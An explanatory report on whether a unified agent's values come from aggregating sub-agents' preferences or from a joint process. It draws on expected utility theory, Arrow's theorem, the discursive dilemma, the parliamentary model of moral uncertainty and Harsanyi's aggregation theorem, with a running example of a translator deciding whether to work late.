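# How a Unified Agent or Set of Values Can Arise from Sub-agents, and How This Differs from Aggregating Preferences

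## Sub-agents, selves and values: the basic ideas

People often describe a single person as a collection of parts that want different things. Suppose it is eleven at night and Nora, a translator, has about four hours of work left on a chapter due at nine in the morning. She can finish it tonight, work one more hour and send what she has, or go to bed. She would say that part of her wants to finish and part of her wants to sleep. But whichever she chooses, a single person acts and is responsible for the choice in the morning.

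This way of talking raises two questions. The first is what makes the parts one agent rather than two agents sharing a body. The second is where that agent's values come from. If Nora on the whole cares more about the chapter than about sleep, her priorities may follow from what the parts want by some rule, as an election result follows from the ballots, or they may arise in some other way. The questions are separate because an army under one commander acts as a unit, whatever the source of its aims. Both questions also apply to companies, to states and to AI systems built from components with aims of their own.

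### Agents, preferences and utilities

In this report, an agent is a system whose behaviour we can usefully explain by its goals and beliefs. This is broader than the usual sense in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reserves the word for an entity, usually a person, capable of deliberation and action. A sub-agent is a component of a larger agent, and we can ascribe goals to it too. On the view known as coalitional agency, each sub-agent consists of further sub-agents. There is disagreement about how agent-like a component must be to count as a sub-agent. Nora's urge to sleep has an aim in some sense, but it is much less clear whether it has beliefs, or could make a plan or keep a promise.

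A preference ranks one option above another. Economists who favour "revealed preference" theory equate preferences with choices, or with dispositions to choose, while most philosophers take them to be judgements that explain choices. Ignoring this difference often does little harm when discussing whole people, but it immediately causes problems when discussing their parts, because the part of Nora that wants to sleep never chooses anything alone.

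A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. If the numbers represent only a ranking, any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, so averaging them is meaningless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble gives even odds of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average utility, 3 compared with 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

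Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got more informative numbers out of gambles. Suppose Nora ranks finishing first, the extra hour second and bed last. Give finishing a utility of 1 and bed a utility of 0. Now ask what chance of finishing, with bed as the alternative, would be exactly as good to her as the extra hour for certain. If she answers 60 per cent, the extra hour has a utility of 0.6. The zero and the unit are arbitrary (with bed at 10 and finishing at 60, the hour comes out at 40), but the relative distances are now real information. The expected utility of any gamble *L* is then the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

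EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*O*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*O*₂) + …

These numbers cannot be compared between people. Finishing may score 1 for both Nora and a colleague with the same ranking, even if it is a triumph for Nora and only the least bad option for the colleague. The same problem arises within Nora if two parts of her each have their own scale. A 1 for the working part may not be worth the same as a 1 for the resting part, so adding them requires a further assumption.

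### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences over gambles meet four conditions, those preferences rank the gambles by expected utility.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent ranks one above the other or holds them level. Nora can always compare a finished chapter with a night's sleep.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. If Nora prefers finishing to the extra hour, and the extra hour to bed, she prefers finishing to bed.
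- Continuity: if B falls between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Some chance of finishing, with bed otherwise, is worth the same to Nora as the extra hour for certain.
- Independence: a preference between two options survives when one mixes both, in the same proportion, with a third. If Nora prefers finishing to bed, she also prefers "heads I finish, tails there is a power cut" to "heads I go to bed, tails there is a power cut".

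An agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The theorem shows that an observer could represent Nora as maximising expected utility, whether or not she calculates anything. It takes her preferences as given, so it doesn't answer the second question.

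Each of the four rules can be disputed. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. They doubt, for example, that everyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. A common fallback is to allow gaps in a person's preferences as long as they could be filled without breaking the other rules. Critics of continuity point out that few people would accept a gamble between ten dollars and death, whatever the odds. The standard reply is that people already accept a small risk of death when they cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

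The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose Nora prefers the extra hour to bed, finishing to the extra hour, and bed to finishing. Someone could offer her a series of swaps, charge a small fee for the last, and leave her where she began but with less money. Some philosophers still think that transitivity can fail when a different feature matters in each comparison. With three cars, for example, speed might matter between the first and second, safety between the second and third, and beauty between the third and first. Nora's position is similar if a different part of her prevails in each comparison.

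Independence has the most famous counterexample, which the French economist Maurice Allais put forward in 1953. In a draw with 100 tickets, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure money. If the payment on those 66 tickets is then cut to nothing in both options, the choice is between 34 chances of $2,400 and 33 chances of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the bigger prize. Independence forbids the switch, because the only change was common to both options. But people have a reason to switch, since only the first choice offered a guaranteed payment. Whether that reason is a good one matters for composite agents, because the best-known argument for adding up the parts' utilities needs independence to hold for the whole as well as for each part.

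### Rules for combining preferences

An aggregation rule takes the parts' preferences, utilities or beliefs as given and returns a single collective ranking, choice or belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it as a function that assigns an output to every admissible profile, where a profile is a list with one entry for each individual.

Even small cases allow many rules. If Nora has two parts and two options, finishing or going to bed, and each part backs one option, there are four possible profiles. For each profile, a rule can return finishing, bed or a tie, so there are 3⁴, or 81, different rules. One is majority rule. Another always follows the working part and ignores the other one, which social choice theorists call a dictatorship. Saying that Nora's values are *some* function of her parts' values therefore tells us little unless we specify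 the function.

An aggregation rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs, so two different procedures that always give the same results count as the same rule. Each rule is also defined for a fixed set of individuals facing a fixed problem, so majority rule among two individuals is, strictly speaking, a different mathematical object from majority rule among three.

*Social Choice Theory*, in the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science, notes in its definition of aggregation rules that "collective preferences" may or may not inherit the properties of the individual ones. Even if each individual's preferences are well ordered, the collective preferences may not be.

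### Three claims that come apart

Discussions of a divided mind tend to conflate three claims: that a mind has many parts, that those parts are agents, and that the values of the whole are a function of the values of the parts. One can accept only the first claim, or accept the first two and reject the third.

The idea that the mind has parts is very old. Plato divided the soul, and in the eighteenth century David Hume described the mind as a bundle of perceptions in constant flux, with nothing simple and unchanging underneath, in *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He compared it to a republic, whose members are connected by ties of government and subordination and give rise to successors who carry it on. A republic can replace its members, and even its laws and constitution, and still be the same republic. Similarly, a person can change in character and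 remain the same person, because the parts stay connected as causes and effects that "mutually produce, destroy, influence, and modify each other".

But Hume's citizens are impressions and ideas, such as a feeling of heat, a memory or a flash of anger. None of them pursues a goal based on beliefs, so they are parts of a mind but not agents. Hume is also addressing the first of the two questions, what makes the parts one. He thinks the identity people ascribe to a mind is "fictitious", something the imagination supplies as it moves easily from one perception to related ones.

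Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, based a theory of mind on the comparison with a society. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) proposes that one can build a mind from many little parts, each of them mindless. He calls these parts "agents", but his *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agent as any part or process of the mind simple enough to understand by itself, which doesn't attribute any aims to it. Larger assemblies, which he calls "agencies", can have goals in the sense that they contain a description of some end state and act to bring the world closer to it. A person's agencies may have different goals without the person being aware of them. Minsky's agencies are therefore sub-agents in a limited sense. He kept them limited because explaining Nora's late night by a little Nora inside who loves work only moves the puzzle one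 level down. He lists this idea under "homunculus" in the glossary and dismisses it as unproductive and paradoxical.

Minsky also shows how sub-agents can have aims while the behaviour of the whole follows from something other than a combination of those aims. In *Conflict*, a section about a child with building blocks, an agent named Builder works to make a tower taller and another named Wrecker works to knock it down. Both work under a higher-level agent, Play-with-Blocks. A long conflict between them weakens Play-with-Blocks against its rivals, such as Play-with-Dolls. A longer one weakens Play itself, and then Eat or Sleep may take control. If Eat does, the child goes to the kitchen, which neither Builder nor Wrecker aimed at. Two children with identical Builders and Wreckers could therefore act differently if the conflict lasted longer in one of them.

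The third claim has content only if the outcome is a function of the parts' values, perhaps together with their beliefs. The outcome of any mechanism, even a clock, depends on something, so it isn't enough to point to the strength of each agent, the timing or how hungry the child is. Parts can also be agents without their values determining those of the whole. The trustees of a charitable trust, for example, are agents in the fullest sense, but the founder's deed fixes what the trust is for, whatever the trustees would like. However, anyone who holds the third claim must also defend some version of the second, because a function of the parts' values needs parts that have values.

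### A function or a process

Suppose now that Nora's parts do have values. There remain two quite different pictures of how hers could come from theirs.

On one view, Nora's working part and resting part each start with a ranking of the three options, and a rule combines these into a ranking for Nora. A different rule might give Nora a different ranking, but it would not change the parts' own rankings. Voting, adding up utilities and bargaining all work this way in their textbook forms.

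On the other picture, the parts change as they interact. After a year of bad late nights, the part of Nora that cares about work may come to want fewer hours and a clear head, and the part that wants rest may come to want the kind of rest that follows a finished job. There are no fixed preferences to aggregate, because the interactions that shape the whole's values also shape those of the parts. We can call this process joint value formation.

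Minsky's *Emotion* describes a case much like Nora's. An agency called Work needs to hold off Sleep but can't do so directly, so it triggers a fantasy about a professional rival. The fantasy arouses Anger, which keeps Sleep away. Minsky calls it exploitation when one agency uses another without understanding how it works. He adds in *Emotional Exploitation* that the amount of anger matters, since too little lets a person become drowsy again and too much makes them forget what they were trying to do. Nothing here resembles a vote or a deal. Minsky thinks that the specialised systems behind the emotions have little to do with one another in infancy and grow together later, as they learn to exploit one another. But the example shows only that one agency can use another, not that it can come to share the other's goals.

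Ordinary descriptions of inner conflict often leave unclear whether sub-agents' preferences are being aggregated or the sub-agents are giving rise to a unified agent or set of values. For example, Abram Demski's *In Defense of Goodness* (2025) calls personal values a "negotiated aggregation". The word "aggregation" suggests the first, but "negotiated" leaves room for the second.

The two pictures make different predictions. If a fixed rule determines Nora's values, the same rankings must always give the same result. Which part prevailed last week, or the order in which the options came up, can matter only by changing the rankings. If a process determines her values, two Noras who start with the same parts could develop permanently different values because their first months differed.

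A defender of aggregation can answer some of this by applying the rule afresh each day to whatever the parts want that day. But the rule then describes Nora only as she is each day, and something else has to explain why the inputs changed. If parts appear or vanish, the rule itself also changes, because each rule is defined for a fixed set of individuals. Hume's republic easily allows for this, since its membership and constitution can change. But causal links run through brainwashing just as they run through growing up, so a defender of the process picture still has to explain why Nora's changed values would be hers.

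## Voting among the parts of one person

If a fixed rule does turn the parts' rankings into Nora's, majority voting is the obvious candidate. Nora might also have a careful part, which dreads mistakes. The working part ranks the options as before. The resting part most wants her to go to bed, but if she must stay up, it would rather she finished so that she could sleep late the next day. The careful part most wants her to do one good hour of work, and would rather she went to bed than translated half asleep until three.

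| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working part | finish | extra hour | bed |
| Resting part | bed | finish | extra hour |
| Careful part | extra hour | bed | finish |

The parts now vote on the options two at a time. Finishing beats the extra hour by two votes to one, with the careful part against. The extra hour beats bed by two to one, with the resting part against. Bed beats finishing by two to one, with the working part against. Each part has a consistent ranking, but Nora's preferences as a whole form a cycle, the same one that exposed her to the money pump.

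This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth century. Nora could still reach a decision by holding two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, but then the option left out of the first vote would win. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore set the result. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) count this among the penalties of a cycle.

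### May's marriage partners

Kenneth May looked for such cycles in real people. He argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that we should expect circular preferences when people judge by many criteria. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, whom Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe as follows.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
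|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. If each criterion has one vote, the result is a cycle. Seventeen of the students, or 27 per cent, chose in a cycle, all in this direction. The other 45 gave consistent rankings, and 21 of them ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent.

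May took the shared direction as evidence that the seventeen were following majority rule. It is good evidence against mere carelessness, because if each person's preferences had been equally likely to cycle in either direction, the chance of all seventeen agreeing would have been 1 in 65,536.

But another process would produce similar numbers. Suppose a student answers each question by looking at one criterion, picked at random. In each pair, the candidate favoured by two of the three criteria then has a two-thirds chance of being chosen. The student will produce May's cycle with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27, and the reverse cycle with probability 1/27. Of 62 students, about eighteen would produce the first and two the second, and May found seventeen and none. This can't be how all 62 chose, because only about nine would then have ranked the candidates by intelligence, fewer than May found.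 Still, the seventeen may have been wavering between criteria rather than counting how many favoured each candidate.

A person's choices can also form a cycle without anything like a vote. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a rule that Amos Tversky studied in 1969. An employer choosing between two candidates picks the one with the higher IQ score, unless the scores differ by less than three points, in which case the employer picks the one with more experience. If three candidates have scores of 115, 117 and 119, and seven, three and no years of experience respectively, the employer prefers the 115 to the 117, the 117 to the 119, and the 119 to the 115.

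Later work suggests that stable cycles are rarer than May thought. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reexamined Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies of supposedly intransitive people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was lacking. *Transitive Mate Preferences* studied May's own subject with a better design, in which participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners. Four models that assume transitive preferences all fitted the choices better than four that allow cycles. So most people seem to rank options consistently most of the time, even when their criteria conflict. How they do it is a puzzle, because other rules for combining criteria have problems too, not just majority rule.

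### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every rule that takes in the voters' rankings and nothing else. With at least two voters and at least three options, he proved that none of them can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Collective ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking.
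- Pareto: if every voter prefers X to Y, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* defines it, the voters' preferences between two options settle the collective comparison of those two. (This has nothing to do with the independence axiom for gambles.)
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter's preferences always prevail.

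Majority rule meets every condition except collective ordering. The theorem means that any repair will break something else.

Marginal Revolution's *Popularizing Arrow's Theorem II* (2010) points out that Arrow's theorem covers any way of combining any rankings, whether or not anyone votes. The theorem therefore applies to a single person if that person's own preferences come from combining several rankings, although the post concludes that group choice is not like individual choice. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause made the case for applying it to individuals in a 1986 essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls in his breast. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, likewise questioned the common belief that individual choice is the easy case. Whether they are right depends on whether Arrow's conditions are as reasonable for the parts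 of a mind as for citizens.

Non-dictatorship seems much less compelling as a requirement among the parts of one person. Nobody is oppressed if Nora's love of her work always wins, and the 21 students who ranked partners by intelligence may have been under a dictator of this kind. But allowing a dictator only helps with single-minded people. If one part always prevails, the person's values are that part's values, and the other parts contribute only where it is indifferent.

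The Pareto condition is hard to fault. If someone keeps a vow that every part of her seems to want to break, a defender of the condition can count whatever holds her to the vow as another part.

Peter Fishburn argued in 1970 that it is unreasonable to require a society's preferences to be transitive, because transitivity conflicts with majority rule. Bar-Hillel and Margalit think that even for an individual, other considerations can sometimes outweigh transitivity. They may be right about particular choices. But an agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function, so giving up transitivity doesn't help explain how the parts come to share one.

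Susan Hurley attacked the condition of unrestricted domain in *Natural Reasons* (1989) and in earlier work. A citizen could rank three candidates in any order, but a criterion such as wealth can rank May's three partners in only one order, given how much money each of them has. If the other combinations of rankings are impossible, a rule is not defective because it cannot handle them. This seems correct for criteria, but relying on it has two problems. First, Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the theorem in 1976 for a single fixed set of rankings, provided the options are varied enough and the rule treats options with the same pattern of support alike. Second, drives aren't tied to the facts as criteria are, so the resting part of Nora may rank the same three options differently on Monday and on Thursday.

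Sometimes the parts' rankings have a structure that prevents cycles. Nora's options lie on a line, at zero, one and four hours of work. Suppose each part has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it. Then the resting part must prefer the extra hour to finishing. With that change to the table, the extra hour beats both other options by two votes to one, and there is no cycle. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences of this shape, one option always beats every other by majority vote. This is not guaranteed when the options differ in several ways at once, as May's partners did.

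### Strengths of desire

The remaining condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, forbids Nora's ranking of two options from changing unless one of her parts changes how it ranks those two. The Borda count violates this condition. It gives two points to each part's first choice, one to its second and none to its third, so every option in the original table gets three points. If the resting part swaps its second and third choices, as Black's condition requires, the extra hour rises to four points, bed stays at three and finishing drops to two. Bed and finishing were tied, but Nora now ranks bed higher, although each part still ranks those two as it did before.

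This is easier to defend within one person than in an election, where it would look like a flaw because adding or moving a hopeless candidate can change who wins. If the resting part now ranks another option between bed and finishing, perhaps its preference for bed over finishing has grown stronger. But the number of options between two others is weak evidence of strength, because even neighbours in a ranking can be far apart in value. Knowing the actual strength of each desire would be much better, but Arrow's framework excludes that information.

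Giving each part a utility function is not enough for a voting rule to take strength of preference into account. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility still holds if each voter's utilities are on a separate scale. The utilities must share a common scale. A rule can then add them up, and it will never produce a cycle because totals can always be put in order. John Harsanyi's theorem provides an argument for adding utilities. *Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) opens with remarks by Arrow and Harsanyi. Arrow asks what objects we are adding up, and says, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." Harsanyi imagines deciding which friend to give a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He would surely consider, among other things, who would enjoy it most.

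If people can make such comparisons between friends, comparing the desires of one person should be easier. Nora's parts share a brain and a body, and she can often tell that she is more tired than keen. Bar-Hillel and Margalit observe that people can trade one criterion off against another, and are more inclined to do so once they notice that their preferences form a cycle. This is probably the best reason to think that individuals, unlike electorates, escape Arrow's result.

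It is hard to say what the common scale measures. If the stronger desire is by definition the one that wins, then strength can't explain why it won. Asking how much Nora would pay for an early night doesn't help, because she answers as a whole person, after her parts have somehow been combined. How strong a desire feels is separate from whether it wins, but it may be the wrong thing to measure. A smoker trying to quit can feel an overwhelming craving and still give it no weight in deciding how to live. The theorem shows that the parts' rankings alone are not enough, in general, to build a person's values. It doesn't rule out building them from the rankings plus something else, but anyone who proposes this has to say where the addition comes from.

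### The discursive dilemma

Majority voting can give conflicting results even with two options. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, imagines one person comparing candidates X and Y on three issues, using five criteria for each. Three of the criteria favour X on two issues out of three, and the other two favour Y on all three. If each criterion has one vote, X wins by three to two. But if the person first settles each issue by majority, Y can win all three issues by three to two. Nurmi infers that such a person has no preference between X and Y. One could equally say that the person has two voting rules and hasn't chosen between them.

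The same problem affects beliefs. Suppose Nora's parts agree that she should finish tonight if and only if the deadline is firm and she can still work well, but they disagree about whether those conditions hold.

| | Is the deadline firm? | Is she fit to work well? | Should she finish tonight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working part | yes | yes | yes |
| Resting part | no | yes | no |
| Careful part | yes | no | no |
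| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each part is consistent, the majority is inconsistent because it accepts both premises and the principle that links them to the conclusion, but rejects the conclusion. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this pattern in courts with several judges. Philip Pettit saw that it could arise in any group that votes on connected questions and named it the discursive dilemma.

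Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent judgements on two propositions and their conjunction if it accepts any combination of consistent judgements, treats all members alike, and treats every proposition in the same way. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that a group needs a reasonably consistent set of attitudes to act as one agent, because it cannot plan from contradictory beliefs. It therefore cannot follow its members' majority on every proposition, and must hold at least one view that most of them reject.

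Nora could let the majority decide the premises and accept the conclusion that follows, in which case she finishes, against the judgement of two of her three parts. Or she could let the majority decide only the conclusion and go to bed, giving up a premise that most of her parts accept. Either way, unity requires at least some process that considers all the judgements together and makes them consistent, which voting on each question separately cannot do.

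Voting on premises and deducing the conclusion is still an aggregation rule, so the argument doesn't show that the whole has a mind of its own, in the sense of having attitudes that don't come from the parts. List and Pettit hold that the members' attitudes, taken together, fix the group's. They deny only that one can work out the group's attitude to a proposition from the members' attitudes to that proposition alone.

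The argument also doesn't establish which procedure Nora should use, or why the outvoted parts would go along with it. The result can also depend on the order in which the questions come up. If they come up over several weeks and she sticks to her earlier answers, she will finish the chapter when the premises came up first, but go to bed when the conclusion came up before one of the premises.

### A parliament with a lottery

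Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop a proposal by Nick Bostrom for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Newberry and Ord's preferred system gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This is equivalent to drawing one ballot at random, so it is often called random-ballot voting.

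Random-ballot voting avoids Arrow's result because it gives each option a probability rather than a rank. No part dictates, and any option that every part puts first is certain to win. But the cycle remains in the probabilities. If Nora's parts draw a ballot for each pair of options in the original table, finishing has a two-thirds chance of beating the extra hour, the extra hour has the same chance of beating bed, and bed has the same chance of beating finishing. If Nora acts on these draws, she has an orderly way to make decisions, but we still can't say what she prefers.

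The lottery gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. Suppose the working part has 60 delegates and values finishing at 10, the extra hour at 8 and bed at 0. The resting part has 40 and values bed at 10, the extra hour at 8 and finishing at 0. Under ordinary voting, the working part wins and has no reason to negotiate. Under the lottery, if each part votes for its favourite, the working part can expect 6 and the resting part 4. If both vote for the extra hour, each gets 8. Neither part needs to know how its scale compares with the other's.

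In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40 per cent credence to a view on which only human welfare counts, 30 per cent to one that includes vertebrates, 10 per cent to one that includes all animals, and 20 per cent to a ban on pork. If she followed her most probable theory, she would choose the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would have linguine with clams, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, which is few delegates' first choice but which none of them strongly opposes. They also see an advantage in basing a theory's number of delegates only on her credence in it, because the theory cannot then gain power by treating everything as at stake. It can gain power that way when values are added up on a common scale.

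In their final version, the delegates bargain and vote believing that the lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. This spares Kira from acting on a view she finds very improbable, but it also loses the lottery's way around Arrow's theorem. Newberry and Ord admit that their parliament can choose A over B, B over C and C over A when it votes on each pair separately. A series of separate decisions can also turn out worse, according to every theory, than another available series. Putting all of life's decisions into one vote would avoid this, but nobody could do that.

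Bargaining creates a further weakness because it undermines the random ballot's incentive to be honest. Without bargaining, a delegate's vote matters only if it is drawn, so each does best to name its real favourite. Once delegates can make deals, they can gain by starting from an extreme position. Suppose the resting part announces that, unless it gets its way, it will vote for Nora to abandon the book altogether. It values that at only 5, but the working part values it at −20. Without a deal, the working part now expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so it would do better to vote for bed itself. The resting part takes a risk, because its own expectation falls from 4 to 2 if the threat fails. But if the working part believes the threat, the resting part gets everything it wants despite having fewer delegates. Newberry and Ord can limit such tactics by stipulating what their imaginary delegates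 know. Nobody can stipulate what real sub-agents know, and they may learn from one night to the next what threats achieve.

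## Adding up the parts' utilities

Adding up the parts' desires on a common scale would spare Nora the cycles that voting produces. But so would multiplying the desires together, or judging each option by its least satisfied part. The best-known argument for addition comes from welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that a society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of its members' utilities if three conditions hold. With Nora as the society and her parts as the members, they are:

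- Each part ranks gambles by expected utility.
- Nora also ranks gambles by expected utility, and she and her parts agree on the probabilities.
- Nora's preferences meet a Pareto condition. In Harsanyi's version, if every part is indifferent between two gambles, then so is she.

It follows that Nora's utility has the form that Mongin (1994) gives in a compact statement of the theorem:

*U* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *b*

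Here *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the parts' utilities, the *a*s are fixed weights, and *b* is a constant that doesn't affect her choices.

Harsanyi's Pareto condition allows a negative weight, which would set Nora against one of her own parts. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use a stronger condition. If one gamble is at least as good as another for every part and better for at least one, the whole must prefer it, which makes every weight positive. Both conditions also prevent Nora from having aims that none of her parts share, which Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state".

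### Why the parts' utilities add

Suppose two gambles have equal expected utility for the working part, and also for the resting part. Both parts are indifferent between them, so Nora must be too. Her utility for a gamble therefore depends only on the expected utilities her parts assign to it, and can be written as a function *F* of that list.

Now suppose she tosses a coin to choose between two gambles. Each part values the toss at the average of its values for the two gambles, because each part maximises expected utility. Nora does the same with her own values. So *F* of the averaged lists must equal the average of *F* for each list. The same reasoning works for any odds. If *x* and *y* are two lists and *p* is a probability, then

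*F*(*px* + (1 − *p*)*y*) = *pF*(*x*) + (1 − *p*)*F*(*y*)

A function with this property can only multiply each number by a fixed weight, add the results, and add a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem using an example about fruit, which makes it easier to see where the weights come from. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. The pair's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Suppose Ann rates an apple at 0.8 and Bob rates a strawberry at 0.5. How good is it for the pair if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

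We could use a coin toss to hand out the fruit in two ways. In the first, both get their fruit on heads and coconuts on tails. In the second, Ann gets her apple and Bob gets a coconut on heads, while Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets his strawberry on tails. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so neither minds which way we use. By the Pareto condition, the two ways are then equally good for the pair. The value of giving both their fruit must therefore equal the value of Ann's apple alone plus the value of Bob's strawberry alone. If the pair's scale puts a banana for Ann alone at 0.6 and a banana for Bob alone at 0.4, the value of giving both their fruit is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.68.

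The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 were already implicit in the pair's ranking, and the proof only derives them from it. So the theorem gives the form of Nora's values if she has consistent preferences of her own and goes along with her parts whenever they agree. It doesn't explain how she came to give work more weight than rest, or how she came to have consistent preferences at all.

Harsanyi's theorem also concerns only one fixed set of utilities. If the resting part's utilities changed next month, Nora's utilities would still be a weighted sum of her parts' utilities, but the weights could be completely different. An aggregation rule has to cover every profile, meaning every possible set of utilities for the parts, so strictly speaking Harsanyi's theorem isn't about aggregation rules. Mongin proves a related theorem that covers many profiles.

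The premise that every part can rank every gamble can be relaxed. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon let both the members and the society have gaps in their preferences. A set of weighted sums then replaces the single sum. Roughly, Nora would prefer one option to another only when it scores higher on every sum in her set.

### Comparing the scales

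Each part's unit of utility is arbitrary. If we multiply all the working part's utilities by ten, we have to divide its weight by ten to keep Nora's preferences the same. So the claim that Nora gives work and rest equal weight is meaningless until someone supplies a common unit.

Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem supplies a common scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that John Broome thought the theorem assumes comparisons between people, while Richard Jeffrey thought we could derive the comparisons from it. They agree with Jacob Nebel and Harsanyi that the theorem neither assumes these comparisons nor lets us derive them. In the fruit example, we add up positions on the pair's own scale. This makes it hard to explain Nora's values by adding up her parts' desires, because the only common scale in the theorem is the one her values already provide.

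Suppose we could compare the parts in some other way, perhaps by looking at her brain. For people, it is then natural to add a principle of impartiality, on which it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, and this puts everyone's utilities on the same scale with equal weights. Impartiality is much less natural for parts, since few people think that a passing craving should count for as much as a lifelong love of one's work. Equal weights would also make the total depend on how we divide her into parts. If we split the resting part into one that wants sleep and one that wants to stop typing, rest would get twice the weight.

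The utility numbers come from choices between gambles, so they reflect a part's attitude to risk as well as how much it wants things. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, total utility falls to about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Amartya Sen used this difference between utility and well-being to argue that the theorem doesn't by itself support utilitarianism, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with him. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), Sen thought Harsanyi's theorems were hardly relevant to social ethics.

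Sen's objection matters less here, since Nora's values needn't track her parts' well-being. But it does mean that her priorities would partly depend on how her parts feel about risk. If the careful part hates gambles, that dislike will shape its utilities, and so affect Nora's choices even when she is taking no risk.

### Alice, Bob and the cake

Richard Ngo, who proposed coalitional agency, thinks that a weighted sum is a poor model of what agents become when they join together. Imagine that Alice and Bob each have a utility that is linear in cake, so that half a cake is exactly half as good as a whole one. They merge into a single agent that gives Alice's utility a weight of *w* and Bob's a weight of 1 − *w*. If Alice gets a share *x* of the cake, the total is

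*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*) = (1 − *w*) + (2*w* − 1)*x*

When *w* is more than a half, the total is highest if Alice gets the whole cake, and when *w* is less than a half, it is highest if Bob does. At exactly a half, *x* drops out of the total, so the merged agent doesn't care how the cake is divided. No weights make it prefer an even split. The same would be true of Nora's four hours if her working part valued every hour of work equally and her resting part valued every hour of rest equally.

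The example depends on the utilities being linear. If each utility is the square root of that person's share, equal weights divide the cake in half, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Alice about 69 per cent. Most desires probably weaken as one satisfies them, so utilities are normally curved. But the linear case illustrates a general result: the merged agent can't care about fairness for its own sake. With linear utilities, Alice and Bob are each indifferent between half the cake and an even chance of all of it. By the Pareto condition, the agent they form must be indifferent too. If it preferred the even split, it would have a value that neither of them had.

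### Diamond's coin

Diamond (1967) raised a related objection in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's paper. Suppose nobody can cut the cake, and giving it to Alice would be as good as giving it to Bob. Many people think tossing a fair coin would be better still, because it gives each of them a chance. But a weighted sum can't rank the coin toss above both of the other options. With equal weights, all three options score a half.

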